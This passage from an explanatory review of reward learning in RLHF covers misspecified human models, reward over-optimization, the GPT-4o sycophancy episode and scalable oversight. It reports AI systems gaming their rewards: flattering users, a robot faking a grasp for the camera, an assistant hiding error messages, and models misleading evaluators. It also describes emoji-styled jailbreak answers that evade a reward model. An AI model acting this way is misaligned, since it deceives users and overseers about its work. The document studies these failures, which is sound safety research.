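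Chan and colleagues also found that biased people can be easier to learn from than rational ones. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward they had, so the learner found out almost nothing about the reward. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise. With a correct model of this short-sightedness, the learner gained about half the information it needed to identify the reward. This benefit requires an accurate model of the bias, so it is a reason to study human error.

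### Options that people never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping catches the eye, without noticing that the same shelf has a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer a preference for bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

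Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four gridworlds. Simulated people demonstrated the best route they were aware of, and a robot inferred from it how much they disliked lava and delay. The table shows how much true reward the robot lost because it was wrong about which routes people had considered. A negative number means the mistake helped.

| Did the person consider the best route? | Routes the robot thought they considered | Average loss |
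|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and some extra | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the real ones and some extra | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and some extra | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the real ones and some extra | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so a typical mistake about the options didn't change what the robot did. The average of 2.059 comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. In these cases the person picks the better of two bad routes, but the robot assumes that several good ones were also available. If the chosen route is longer and crosses more lava than any other route the robot considers, the robot infers that the person prefers long routes and lava.

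These results fit both sides of the theoretical dispute. The error seems harmless in typical cases, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. Because the experiments used randomly chosen sets of routes, they can't show how often real people would fall into the worst cases. In another test with a more realistic bias, where people considered only routes that ended at the goal, the robot lost 0.666.

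Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should overestimate how many options people considered rather than underestimate it, because this makes the worst category less likely. The advice doesn't work in the peanuts example. The robot's list included everything the shopper noticed, but the shopper noticed only one packet, so the robot still saw them choose the worst option on the list.

### Learning the biases from data

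If guessing people's biases is risky, a learner might instead infer them from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann had already shown that this is impossible without some further assumption. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried two such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). One version of their learner first learned how people plan from their behaviour in tasks where it already knew their reward. The other started by assuming that people are close to optimal and adjusted from there.

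Both versions used a neural network to represent a person's planning, and the researchers tested them on simulated people in grids with seven rewarding squares. They measured how much true reward an ideal planner would earn by using the inferred reward. The version with known rewards averaged 89.5% of the maximum, and the version that started near optimality averaged 86.4%. The same network did worse when the researchers assumed the wrong biases instead of learning them, averaging 79.7% when they assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational and 67.0% when they assumed that everyone was optimal.

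When the researchers removed the initial assumption that people are close to optimal, the average fell to 2.6%. The learner still had 8,000 demonstrations, but without that assumption it could barely distinguish what people wanted from what they were bad at. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but in this experiment the assumption of near-optimality, though fairly crude, was enough to fix most of the problem.

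The network also introduced errors of its own, because it could only approximate how people plan. For perfectly rational people, exact calculation with the right human model reached 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned versions. Even for people who kept giving in to nearby temptations they had failed to foresee, an exact planner that ignored this bias reached 96.1%, while the learner that had studied their planning reached 91.1%. But across all the simulated people, including those who also made random mistakes, the exact planner averaged only 71.9%.

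Shah and colleagues concluded that learners need something between fixed assumptions and pure learning from data. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the loss from approximation may now be much smaller, but better networks won't remove the need for a starting assumption.

### What a test on real people would need

To settle the question, an experiment would have to measure the true reward of real people, and Chan and colleagues explain why this is hard. Researchers could compare the inferred reward with what people say they want, but those reports are also biased, and correcting them requires another human model. If that model is wrong in the same way as the learner's, the corrected reports will match the inferred reward even though both are wrong.

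Researchers could get around this by giving people a goal, as in the landing game, instead of trying to discover one. They could pay participants according to a formula that the learner doesn't see. The formula would need to depend on many features, so that many different rewards could explain the same behaviour. The tasks would need delays and uncertain outcomes, so that discounting and mistaken beliefs made a difference. The researchers would fix a series of human models in advance, from crude to detailed, without using the payment formula. They would then measure how much participants would lose if a system acted on the reward inferred with each model in new tasks.

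If average and worst-case losses both fell steadily as the models predicted behaviour better, that would be strong evidence that nearly correct models are good enough. If some participants still lost heavily under the models that predicted them best, the worst-case theorems would describe a practical danger. Testing each person separately would matter because the ten players in the landing game were treated as one, and such pooling can hide the few people for whom a model fails badly.

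Such a test would answer the question only for goals that researchers can assign. Paid participants still have their own wants, such as finishing early or avoiding boredom, and nobody can pay a person to have a particular set of lifelong values. To test whether a model infers those values correctly, researchers would have to assume that people's well-informed choices reveal them, and that assumption is itself part of a human model.

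## How much does optimization enlarge an error in the learned reward?

An error in a learned reward causes harm only when a system acts on that reward. Training on the reward makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly by mistake. The damage depends on where the errors are and how strongly training optimizes the reward. A reward model may give wrong scores to answers that rarely appear in its training data, or it may correctly predict the judgments of evaluators who keep making the same mistake.

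### Mistakes about rare answers

Developers usually check a reward model by its average error on examples like those it learned from. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked when a small average error guarantees a good policy. They let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the training data in which action $a$ appears in situation $s$. They measure the average error $\epsilon$ as a fraction of the full range of rewards, and regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A policy that maximizes the learned reward is certain to have regret below $L$ if

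$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\Delta J}{\Delta r} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\Delta r$ is the gap between the highest and lowest reward for a single action, and $\Delta J$ is the gap between the total rewards of the best and worst policies.

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the terms in $\gamma$, $\Delta J$ and $\Delta r$ cancel. If the rarest possible answer makes up one in a million training examples, the average error has to be below 7 parts in 100 million to keep regret below 0.1.

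The bound depends on the rarest answer because a mistake in rating that answer barely affects the average error. For instance, overrating a one-in-a-million answer by slightly more than 0.1 can make it beat a better one, but adds only about one part in 10 million to the average error. Fluri and colleagues proved that the bound is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the best possible, so it can't be improved much. A language model can give so many different answers that most of them are far rarer than one in a million, so in practice no reward model could meet the bound.

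In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Evaluators mark down harmful answers written normally, but the chatbot could write one with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data contain almost no answers in this style, so the reward model could score them highly without noticeably raising its average error. The chatbot could then learn to give them.

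With enough bad policies, no choice of training data gives a guarantee. If the developers accept an average error of 1%, a hundred bad policies with no answers in common are enough, because at least one of them must account for 1% of the data or less.

These worst-case results show that some reward model with a small average error leads to a bad policy, but not that training is likely to produce that reward model. For example, a network that has learned to penalize bomb instructions in English and French may well recognize them when they are interspersed with emojis. Fluri and colleagues suggest that poor coverage could help explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. But they call their results only weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses.

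### What a KL penalty can prevent

Because of the KL penalty in RLHF, a rare answer needs an unusually high score before the policy will give it often. But Fluri and colleagues proved that, however strong the penalty is, a reward model can predict evaluators' choices almost perfectly on average and still lead to high regret, provided that every prompt has some bad answer that the starting policy is very unlikely to give.

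Under a penalty of strength $\tau$, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(\hat r/\tau)$. An answer that starts at one in a million reaches about 50% if the reward model scores it $14\tau$ above the others. An answer that starts at one in a billion needs $21\tau$. Making the answer a thousand times rarer therefore increases the required mistake by only half. But the answer also appears in a thousand times fewer training comparisons, so an evaluator is much less likely to correct the mistake.

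Whether the penalty works also depends on how often extreme errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as with personal fortunes, and light-tailed if they become rare at least exponentially fast, as with people's heights.

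Suppose a policy replaces a small share of its usual answers with answers that the reward model overrates by at least $x$ points. If the share is $10/x$, the average learned reward rises by about 10 or more. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the original policy produces such overrated answers with probability $1/x^2$ (heavy-tailed) or $e^{-x}$ (light-tailed).

| Overrating $x$ | Share of answers replaced | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
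|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains its 10 points with almost no KL divergence, and more than 99.99% of its answers in the second row are the same as before. The learned reward can therefore rise arbitrarily high while the true reward stays the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They proved that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed error, though training won't necessarily find them. With light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in learned reward. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

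Kwa and colleagues then checked two publicly available reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers were roughly normally distributed and therefore light-tailed. The researchers also searched for strings of text that this model scored as highly as possible. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points, despite a KL divergence of about 13.

This is reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too. The guarantee also requires the errors to be independent of the true reward, and in practice they don't seem to be. Kwa and colleagues expect that rewards from other sources could have heavy-tailed errors, because many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed. Designers can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward, but this wouldn't correct more ordinary mistakes.

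### Mistakes that evaluators share

More data can fix a reward model's mistakes about rare answers, at least in principle, but not a mistake that evaluators make themselves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied what happens when evaluators favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ does this and 0 if it doesn't. They proved that optimization changes how often the behaviour occurs by exactly

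$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{\hat r/\tau}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r/\tau}\big]}.$$

If sycophantic answers tend to have higher values of $e^{\hat r/\tau}$ than the starting policy's other answers, the covariance on the right is positive and sycophancy becomes more common. The formula works for any behaviour, such as writing long answers or apologizing.

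Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's answers are flattering, and that they are no better or worse than its other answers. The reward model gives every flattering answer 1 point too many. Call $1/\tau$ the tilt strength, so that a higher number means stronger optimization. At a tilt strength of 1, each flattering answer's odds rise by a factor of 2.7, and the share of flattering answers becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 2.72}{0.2 \times 2.72 + 0.8} \approx 40\%.$$

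The behaviour goes from occasional to occurring 65% of the time at a tilt strength of 2 and 93% at 4, although the error in the learned reward is still 1 point.

The same optimization also makes good qualities more common. Suppose half the chatbot's answers are helpful, independently of whether they flatter, and helpfulness is worth 1 point in both the true and the learned reward. Suppose also that flattery now does some harm, but the learned reward still gives it an extra point.

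| Tilt strength | Flattering | Helpful | Learned reward | True reward if flattery costs 0.5 | True reward if flattery costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 40% | 73% | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 65% | 88% | 1.53 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 93% | 98% | 1.91 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

The learned reward rises with every row. The true reward first rises and then falls, because helpfulness approaches its limit of 100% while flattery is still becoming more common. If flattery lowers the true reward by half a point, even the strongest optimization in the table leaves users better off than no optimization. If it lowers the true reward by a full point, a tilt strength of 2 is already worse than no optimization.

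Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses the same exponential reweighting and also finds that RLHF helps when the learned reward is right but can amplify any errors in it.

A test under weak optimization can be a poor guide to what happens under strong optimization. Suppose the reward model scores most flattering answers 1 point below other answers, but scores one in a hundred of them 4 points above. At a tilt strength of 1, flattery falls from 20% of answers to 19%. At a strength of 2, it rises to 88%, because the few extreme scores now outweigh everything else. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen.

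### How evaluators' bias gets into the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the error in the reward to comparisons between an answer that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it. If a share $p$ of evaluators prefers the agreeing answer in a pair, the log-odds for that pair are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If evaluators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds across pairs are positive. If 60% of evaluators prefer the agreeing answer in every pair, its learned reward is about 0.4 higher than the correcting answer's.

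The learned reward may not favour agreement even if a majority prefers agreement in most pairs. If 60% prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% do in the tenth, the average log-odds of preferring agreement is slightly negative, because the tenth pair's result is extreme enough to outweigh the rest. If the choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward still favours agreement as long as the bias is large compared with the model's error.

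Evaluators may prefer agreement because it seems kind or supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If so, InstructGPT's customers might have been more biased than the contractors, which complicates the complaint that nobody asked the customers what they thought of its answers. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions may change which answers evaluators prefer, and they propose a plan for testing this. Hiring more evaluators to work under the same conditions wouldn't average out this shared error.

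Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the endorsements did on 30–40% of them.

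They then tested whether this gap predicts the effect of optimization, using best-of-$N$ selection, in which a system generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Sycophancy increased with $N$ on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. A model that had gone through full RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than the model it started from.

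A version of the covariance theorem covers best-of-$N$, with a power of each answer's rank in place of $e^{\hat r/\tau}$. Because only the ranking matters, a tiny error can have a large effect. If 20% of answers are flattering and the reward model scores them even 0.01 above otherwise equal answers, best-of-$N$ picks a flattering answer whenever the sample contains one. This happens 59% of the time with four answers and 97% of the time with sixteen.

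Shapira and colleagues also propose correcting the reward by subtracting a fixed number of points from any answer that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest deduction that keeps such answers from becoming more common than before training, and prove that it changes the trained policy as little as possible. In the flattery example the deduction is 1 point, equal to the error. They haven't yet trained a model with this correction, but earlier work found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection.

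The correction requires a program that can detect agreement with a false belief. Training against that program's judgments could exploit its mistakes, for instance by rewarding answers that hint at agreement without stating it. Developers also have to know about a bias before they can correct it.

### Over-optimization curves

The standard measurements of over-optimization come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a large reward model, the "gold model", in place of people. They had it label about 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score as the true reward.

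They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

for best-of-$N$ selection and

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall. According to the formulas, best-of-$N$ loses its entire gain at twice the distance of the peak, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

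Larger reward models and more data gave higher peaks, although reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that the larger one gained less from optimization but didn't over-optimize more. This is mild evidence that errors don't automatically get worse as the policy becomes more capable. However, the researchers thought neither policy was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for a policy that was.

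They also found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At any distance from the starting policy, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, though this may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but policies can learn to write far longer ones when a short one would do. Random noise alone can't explain the fall. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would keep rising, only more slowly than the learned reward. If the true reward and the noise varied equally, half of the apparent gain would be real.

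*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward.

The curve doesn't always have this shape. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a rise followed by a fall as inevitable for a broad class of best-of-$N$ and related methods, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that steady improvement, immediate decline, and a fall followed by a rise are also possible under certain conditions. An error that adds the same number of points to every answer does no harm, because it doesn't change which answers score highest.

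Recent experiments include an immediate decline. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports what happened when researchers trained a model on legal questions.

| Training step | KL divergence | Reward used in training | Accuracy on 84 test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

By the end of training, the model's answers to 141 of 320 test questions had gone from right to wrong, and only 4 from wrong to right. Its answers had also become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Gao and colleagues' best-of-$N$ experiments reached a KL divergence of about 10, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee safety. They warned against using KL divergence to compare training methods, since a small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour a great deal.

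### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers can safely optimize with a given amount of data. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they proved that the gain in true reward is at most

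$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. The comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the system knows nothing about the rest, so the most it can do is pick the best relevant answer among those $2M$. The best of many draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

If every answer is relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most $3.8\sigma$, and 300,000 allow at most $5.2\sigma$. Developers should therefore let $K$ grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, since faster growth risks over-optimization and slower growth misses possible improvements.

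In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward, and much smaller models learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true reward they reached closely followed the predicted curve, though a slightly different formula fitted the results for the smallest models almost as well. The trend remained when random noise changed a third of the labels.

More data kept raising the peak even when the labels were very noisy, which is encouraging about random errors. But neither Aouad and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues could observe the effect of systematic evaluator error, because in both experiments the large reward model that labelled the answers also defined what counted as good. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since real labels can also differ from what people want. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences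 to future work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real case occurred when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in a release that began on April 24, 2025 and reached all users the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

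The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Because several changes may have contributed, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the ratings.

The explanation fits the theory well. Ratings of this kind usually come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy. Many users may have rated answers that agreed with them slightly too highly, and optimization could then have made such answers much more common.

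OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add such a test, and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when the metrics look good.

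### Can developers stop in time?

People who think crude human models are good enough can accept all of this and still be optimistic. The true reward usually rises before it falls, so developers can optimize moderately and stop near the peak. They can also collect new judgments as the policy changes. In the 2017 experiments, when the reward model received no new judgments during training, a policy learned to play endless rallies in Pong. Developers can also reverse changes that go wrong, as OpenAI did within days.

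Gao and colleagues estimated how much repeated feedback could help. If developers divide the total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the true reward ends up $b\,d\log k$ higher than with a single round, assuming every round follows the same curve. Under this formula, the peak true reward with four rounds would be four times the peak with one. They expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

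*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that retraining the reward model as the policy changed improved results, with diminishing gains. Ordinary RLHF won 59.7% of comparisons according to a gold model, and retraining raised this to 68.6% with two rounds, 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The researchers let the reward model adapt to the policy's internal state during training so that the policy couldn't keep exploiting the same pattern.

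These methods work well when the reward model predicts the evaluators' judgments incorrectly, because new judgments will reveal the error, but they don't help when the evaluators themselves are wrong. In the flattery example, evaluators who give flattery an extra point would see the average score rise from 0.70 to 1.91 as optimization increased, and would find no reason to stop. New comparisons from the same people would contain the same bias. Something like this apparently happened with GPT-4o, when the users who tried the new version approved of it.

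Developers therefore need some other evidence of the true reward to know when to stop early. OpenAI had some: its expert testers noticed a problem before the release, and the company saw it clearly within days. This suggests that developers can catch a systematic error if its effects are visible to someone outside the group that made it. It is less clear whether they can catch one when nobody understands an AI's answers well enough to judge them. Developers can also make the optimization more cautious, for instance by training the system to distrust high scores for unfamiliar answers.

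### A measurement that would help decide

Researchers could measure the gap between what evaluators approve of and what turns out well. They would train the same model at several levels of optimization pressure, using judgments from ordinary evaluators. At each level, new evaluators of the same kind would judge the model's answers. The researchers would also check the answers against evidence the evaluators never saw, such as whether a medical prediction came true, whether repaired software still worked a month later, or what specialists concluded after several days of checking.

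Scores for actual results and for evaluators' approval would each peak at some level of optimization. If actual results peaked first, developers who relied on evaluators would optimize too far, and the distance between the two peaks would measure the excess. Otherwise, they would stop in time. Repeating the experiment with more capable models and more rounds of feedback would show whether the gap was closing or widening.

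Averages can hide one disastrous answer in a million, so the researchers would also need to search for answers that the reward model badly overrates, as Kwa and colleagues did, and measure how large those errors become as the search gets stronger. They would have to begin with tasks whose results people can check within a reasonable time, because they would have no independent evidence to compare with the evaluators' approval for a plan whose consequences take decades or an argument that no specialist can follow.

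## What happens when the AI is more capable than the people judging it?

In the flattery example, evaluators gave every flattering answer the same extra point, and stronger optimization made that point matter more. Greater capability is a separate problem because it changes the evaluators' error itself. Even if developers optimize two systems equally hard, evaluators may catch most of the weaker system's mistakes and miss most of the stronger one's.

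Suppose a weak system answers correctly 60% of the time, and evaluators approve every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. About 6% of the approved answers are then wrong. A stronger system answers correctly 80% of the time, but its mistakes are subtler and evaluators approve half of them. Now about 11% of the approved answers are wrong, although the system makes only half as many mistakes.

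### People approve what they believe happened

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a clear early case. A simulated robot was trained to grasp an object using comparisons from evaluators who watched it on video. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

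The evaluators rightly wanted the robot to grasp the object, but they were wrong about what it had done. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this kind of mistake because it assumes that people know what they are choosing between. The researchers fixed the problem easily because they could see what was really happening in the simulation.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) distinguish evaluators who can't see everything an AI did from evaluators who can see it all but can't understand it. Seeing more doesn't always help, since someone can read every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

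### Rewarding what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what ordinary RLHF learns from evaluators who see only part of what happened. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $o(s)$ the part the evaluator sees, and $G(s)$ the true total reward. After seeing $o(s)$, the evaluator gives each possible course of events $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid o(s))$. The evaluator follows the Boltzmann model, but compares behaviours by their expected reward under these beliefs:

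$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s').$$

With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ (up to a constant) instead of $G$, so training favours whatever looks best to the evaluator.

Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A successful installation is worth 4, a failed one −5, and leaving the computer alone 0. Success and failure are equally likely. An evaluator who sees no messages thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so they rate an empty log at −1.

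| What the assistant does | True reward, on average | Reward the evaluator sees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | −1 |
| Tries, and shows any error | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The best policy is to leave the computer alone, but RLHF would train the assistant to attempt the installation and hide the failures, because the evaluator is only somewhat suspicious of empty logs.

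Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation as evaluators overestimating a policy's reward by more than they would overestimate the best policy's. They also define overjustification, in which a policy gives up real reward to make a good impression, for instance by filling its output with unnecessary logs. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. They prove that if what happened fully determines what evaluators see, then any policy that is best by RLHF's measure but not by true reward must show at least one of these faults.

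Evaluators would avoid the problem if they knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its effects. They would know how often an empty log hides a failure, so they could rate the policy correctly without watching it. These conditions are least realistic when evaluators don't understand the system. For example, ChatGPT users have rated answers based on web pages they never saw.

### How often people approve wrong answers

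The best-known measurements on real people come from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They asked people to judge answers from before and after RLHF, without saying which were which.

In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check an answer and the model's argument for it against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The researchers tried two rewards on the reading task, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to general chatbot comparisons. The programming reward depended on whether a program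 passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from chatbot comparisons | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, although the answers were hardly more often correct. In the first row, evaluators then did worse than chance. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often.

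Later work casts serious doubt on how far these figures apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task scored arguments without seeing the passage. The model under training saw only the beginning of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its score only by making its arguments more convincing. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

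Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the chatbot-comparison reward, full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as training raised the learned reward. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human evaluators. The original study's first author told them that the reward models lacked the passage because human judges in earlier research had lacked it too. Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other aids.

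The original rates are therefore probably much too high as estimates for standard training. They show what can happen when right and wrong answers earn the same reward, which is what critics expect once evaluators can't follow an AI's work. But unlike these models, a highly capable AI would often know the right answer. The corrected experiment suggests that a system may learn to give right answers if that is one way to score well. It doesn't show what the system would learn when wrong answers score even better.

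Neither experiment involved an AI more capable than its judges. The models were small, and the evaluators could probably have found most of the errors given unlimited time. A time limit is a reasonable stand-in for limited ability, but extra hours might not help someone judge an argument they can't understand.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which used prompts from a limited range of subjects, suggests why evaluators miss errors. Its evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, all of which can hide factual mistakes. These cues become less informative as models improve, because any capable model can write a long, formal answer with citations, whether or not it is true.

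### Strong students with weak teachers

A capable system may not need equally capable evaluators. Burns and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 by training a strong language model on labels from a weak one, which stood in for the human, and checking whether the strong model outperformed its teacher. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model closed a substantial part of the performance gap between itself and a GPT-2-level teacher, even though it was trained only to match the teacher's labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

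They measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong student model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has closed half the gap between teacher and ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

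One explanation is that the weak labels draw out knowledge the strong model already has. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses this mathematically in a simplified network. A toddler might point at birds and say "bird", but sometimes point at a kite or a leaf by mistake. A biologist would soon understand which animals the toddler meant, and could then identify birds much better than the toddler can. But if the toddler also called every bat a bird, the biologist couldn't tell whether the word meant birds or flying animals. Similarly, a strong model can easily correct for random errors in its labels, but it may mistake systematic errors for part of what it is meant to learn.

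*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students of weak teachers still do worse than models trained on correct labels. Confidently wrong labels do the most damage, especially on data unlike the student's training data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites large experiments in which too many teacher-labelled examples eventually wiped out the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable than its teacher. This result fits Yudkowsky's argument that good learners also learn systematic mistakes.

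*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the highest recent scores. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding tasks, but another of their methods worked on the mathematics but not the coding.

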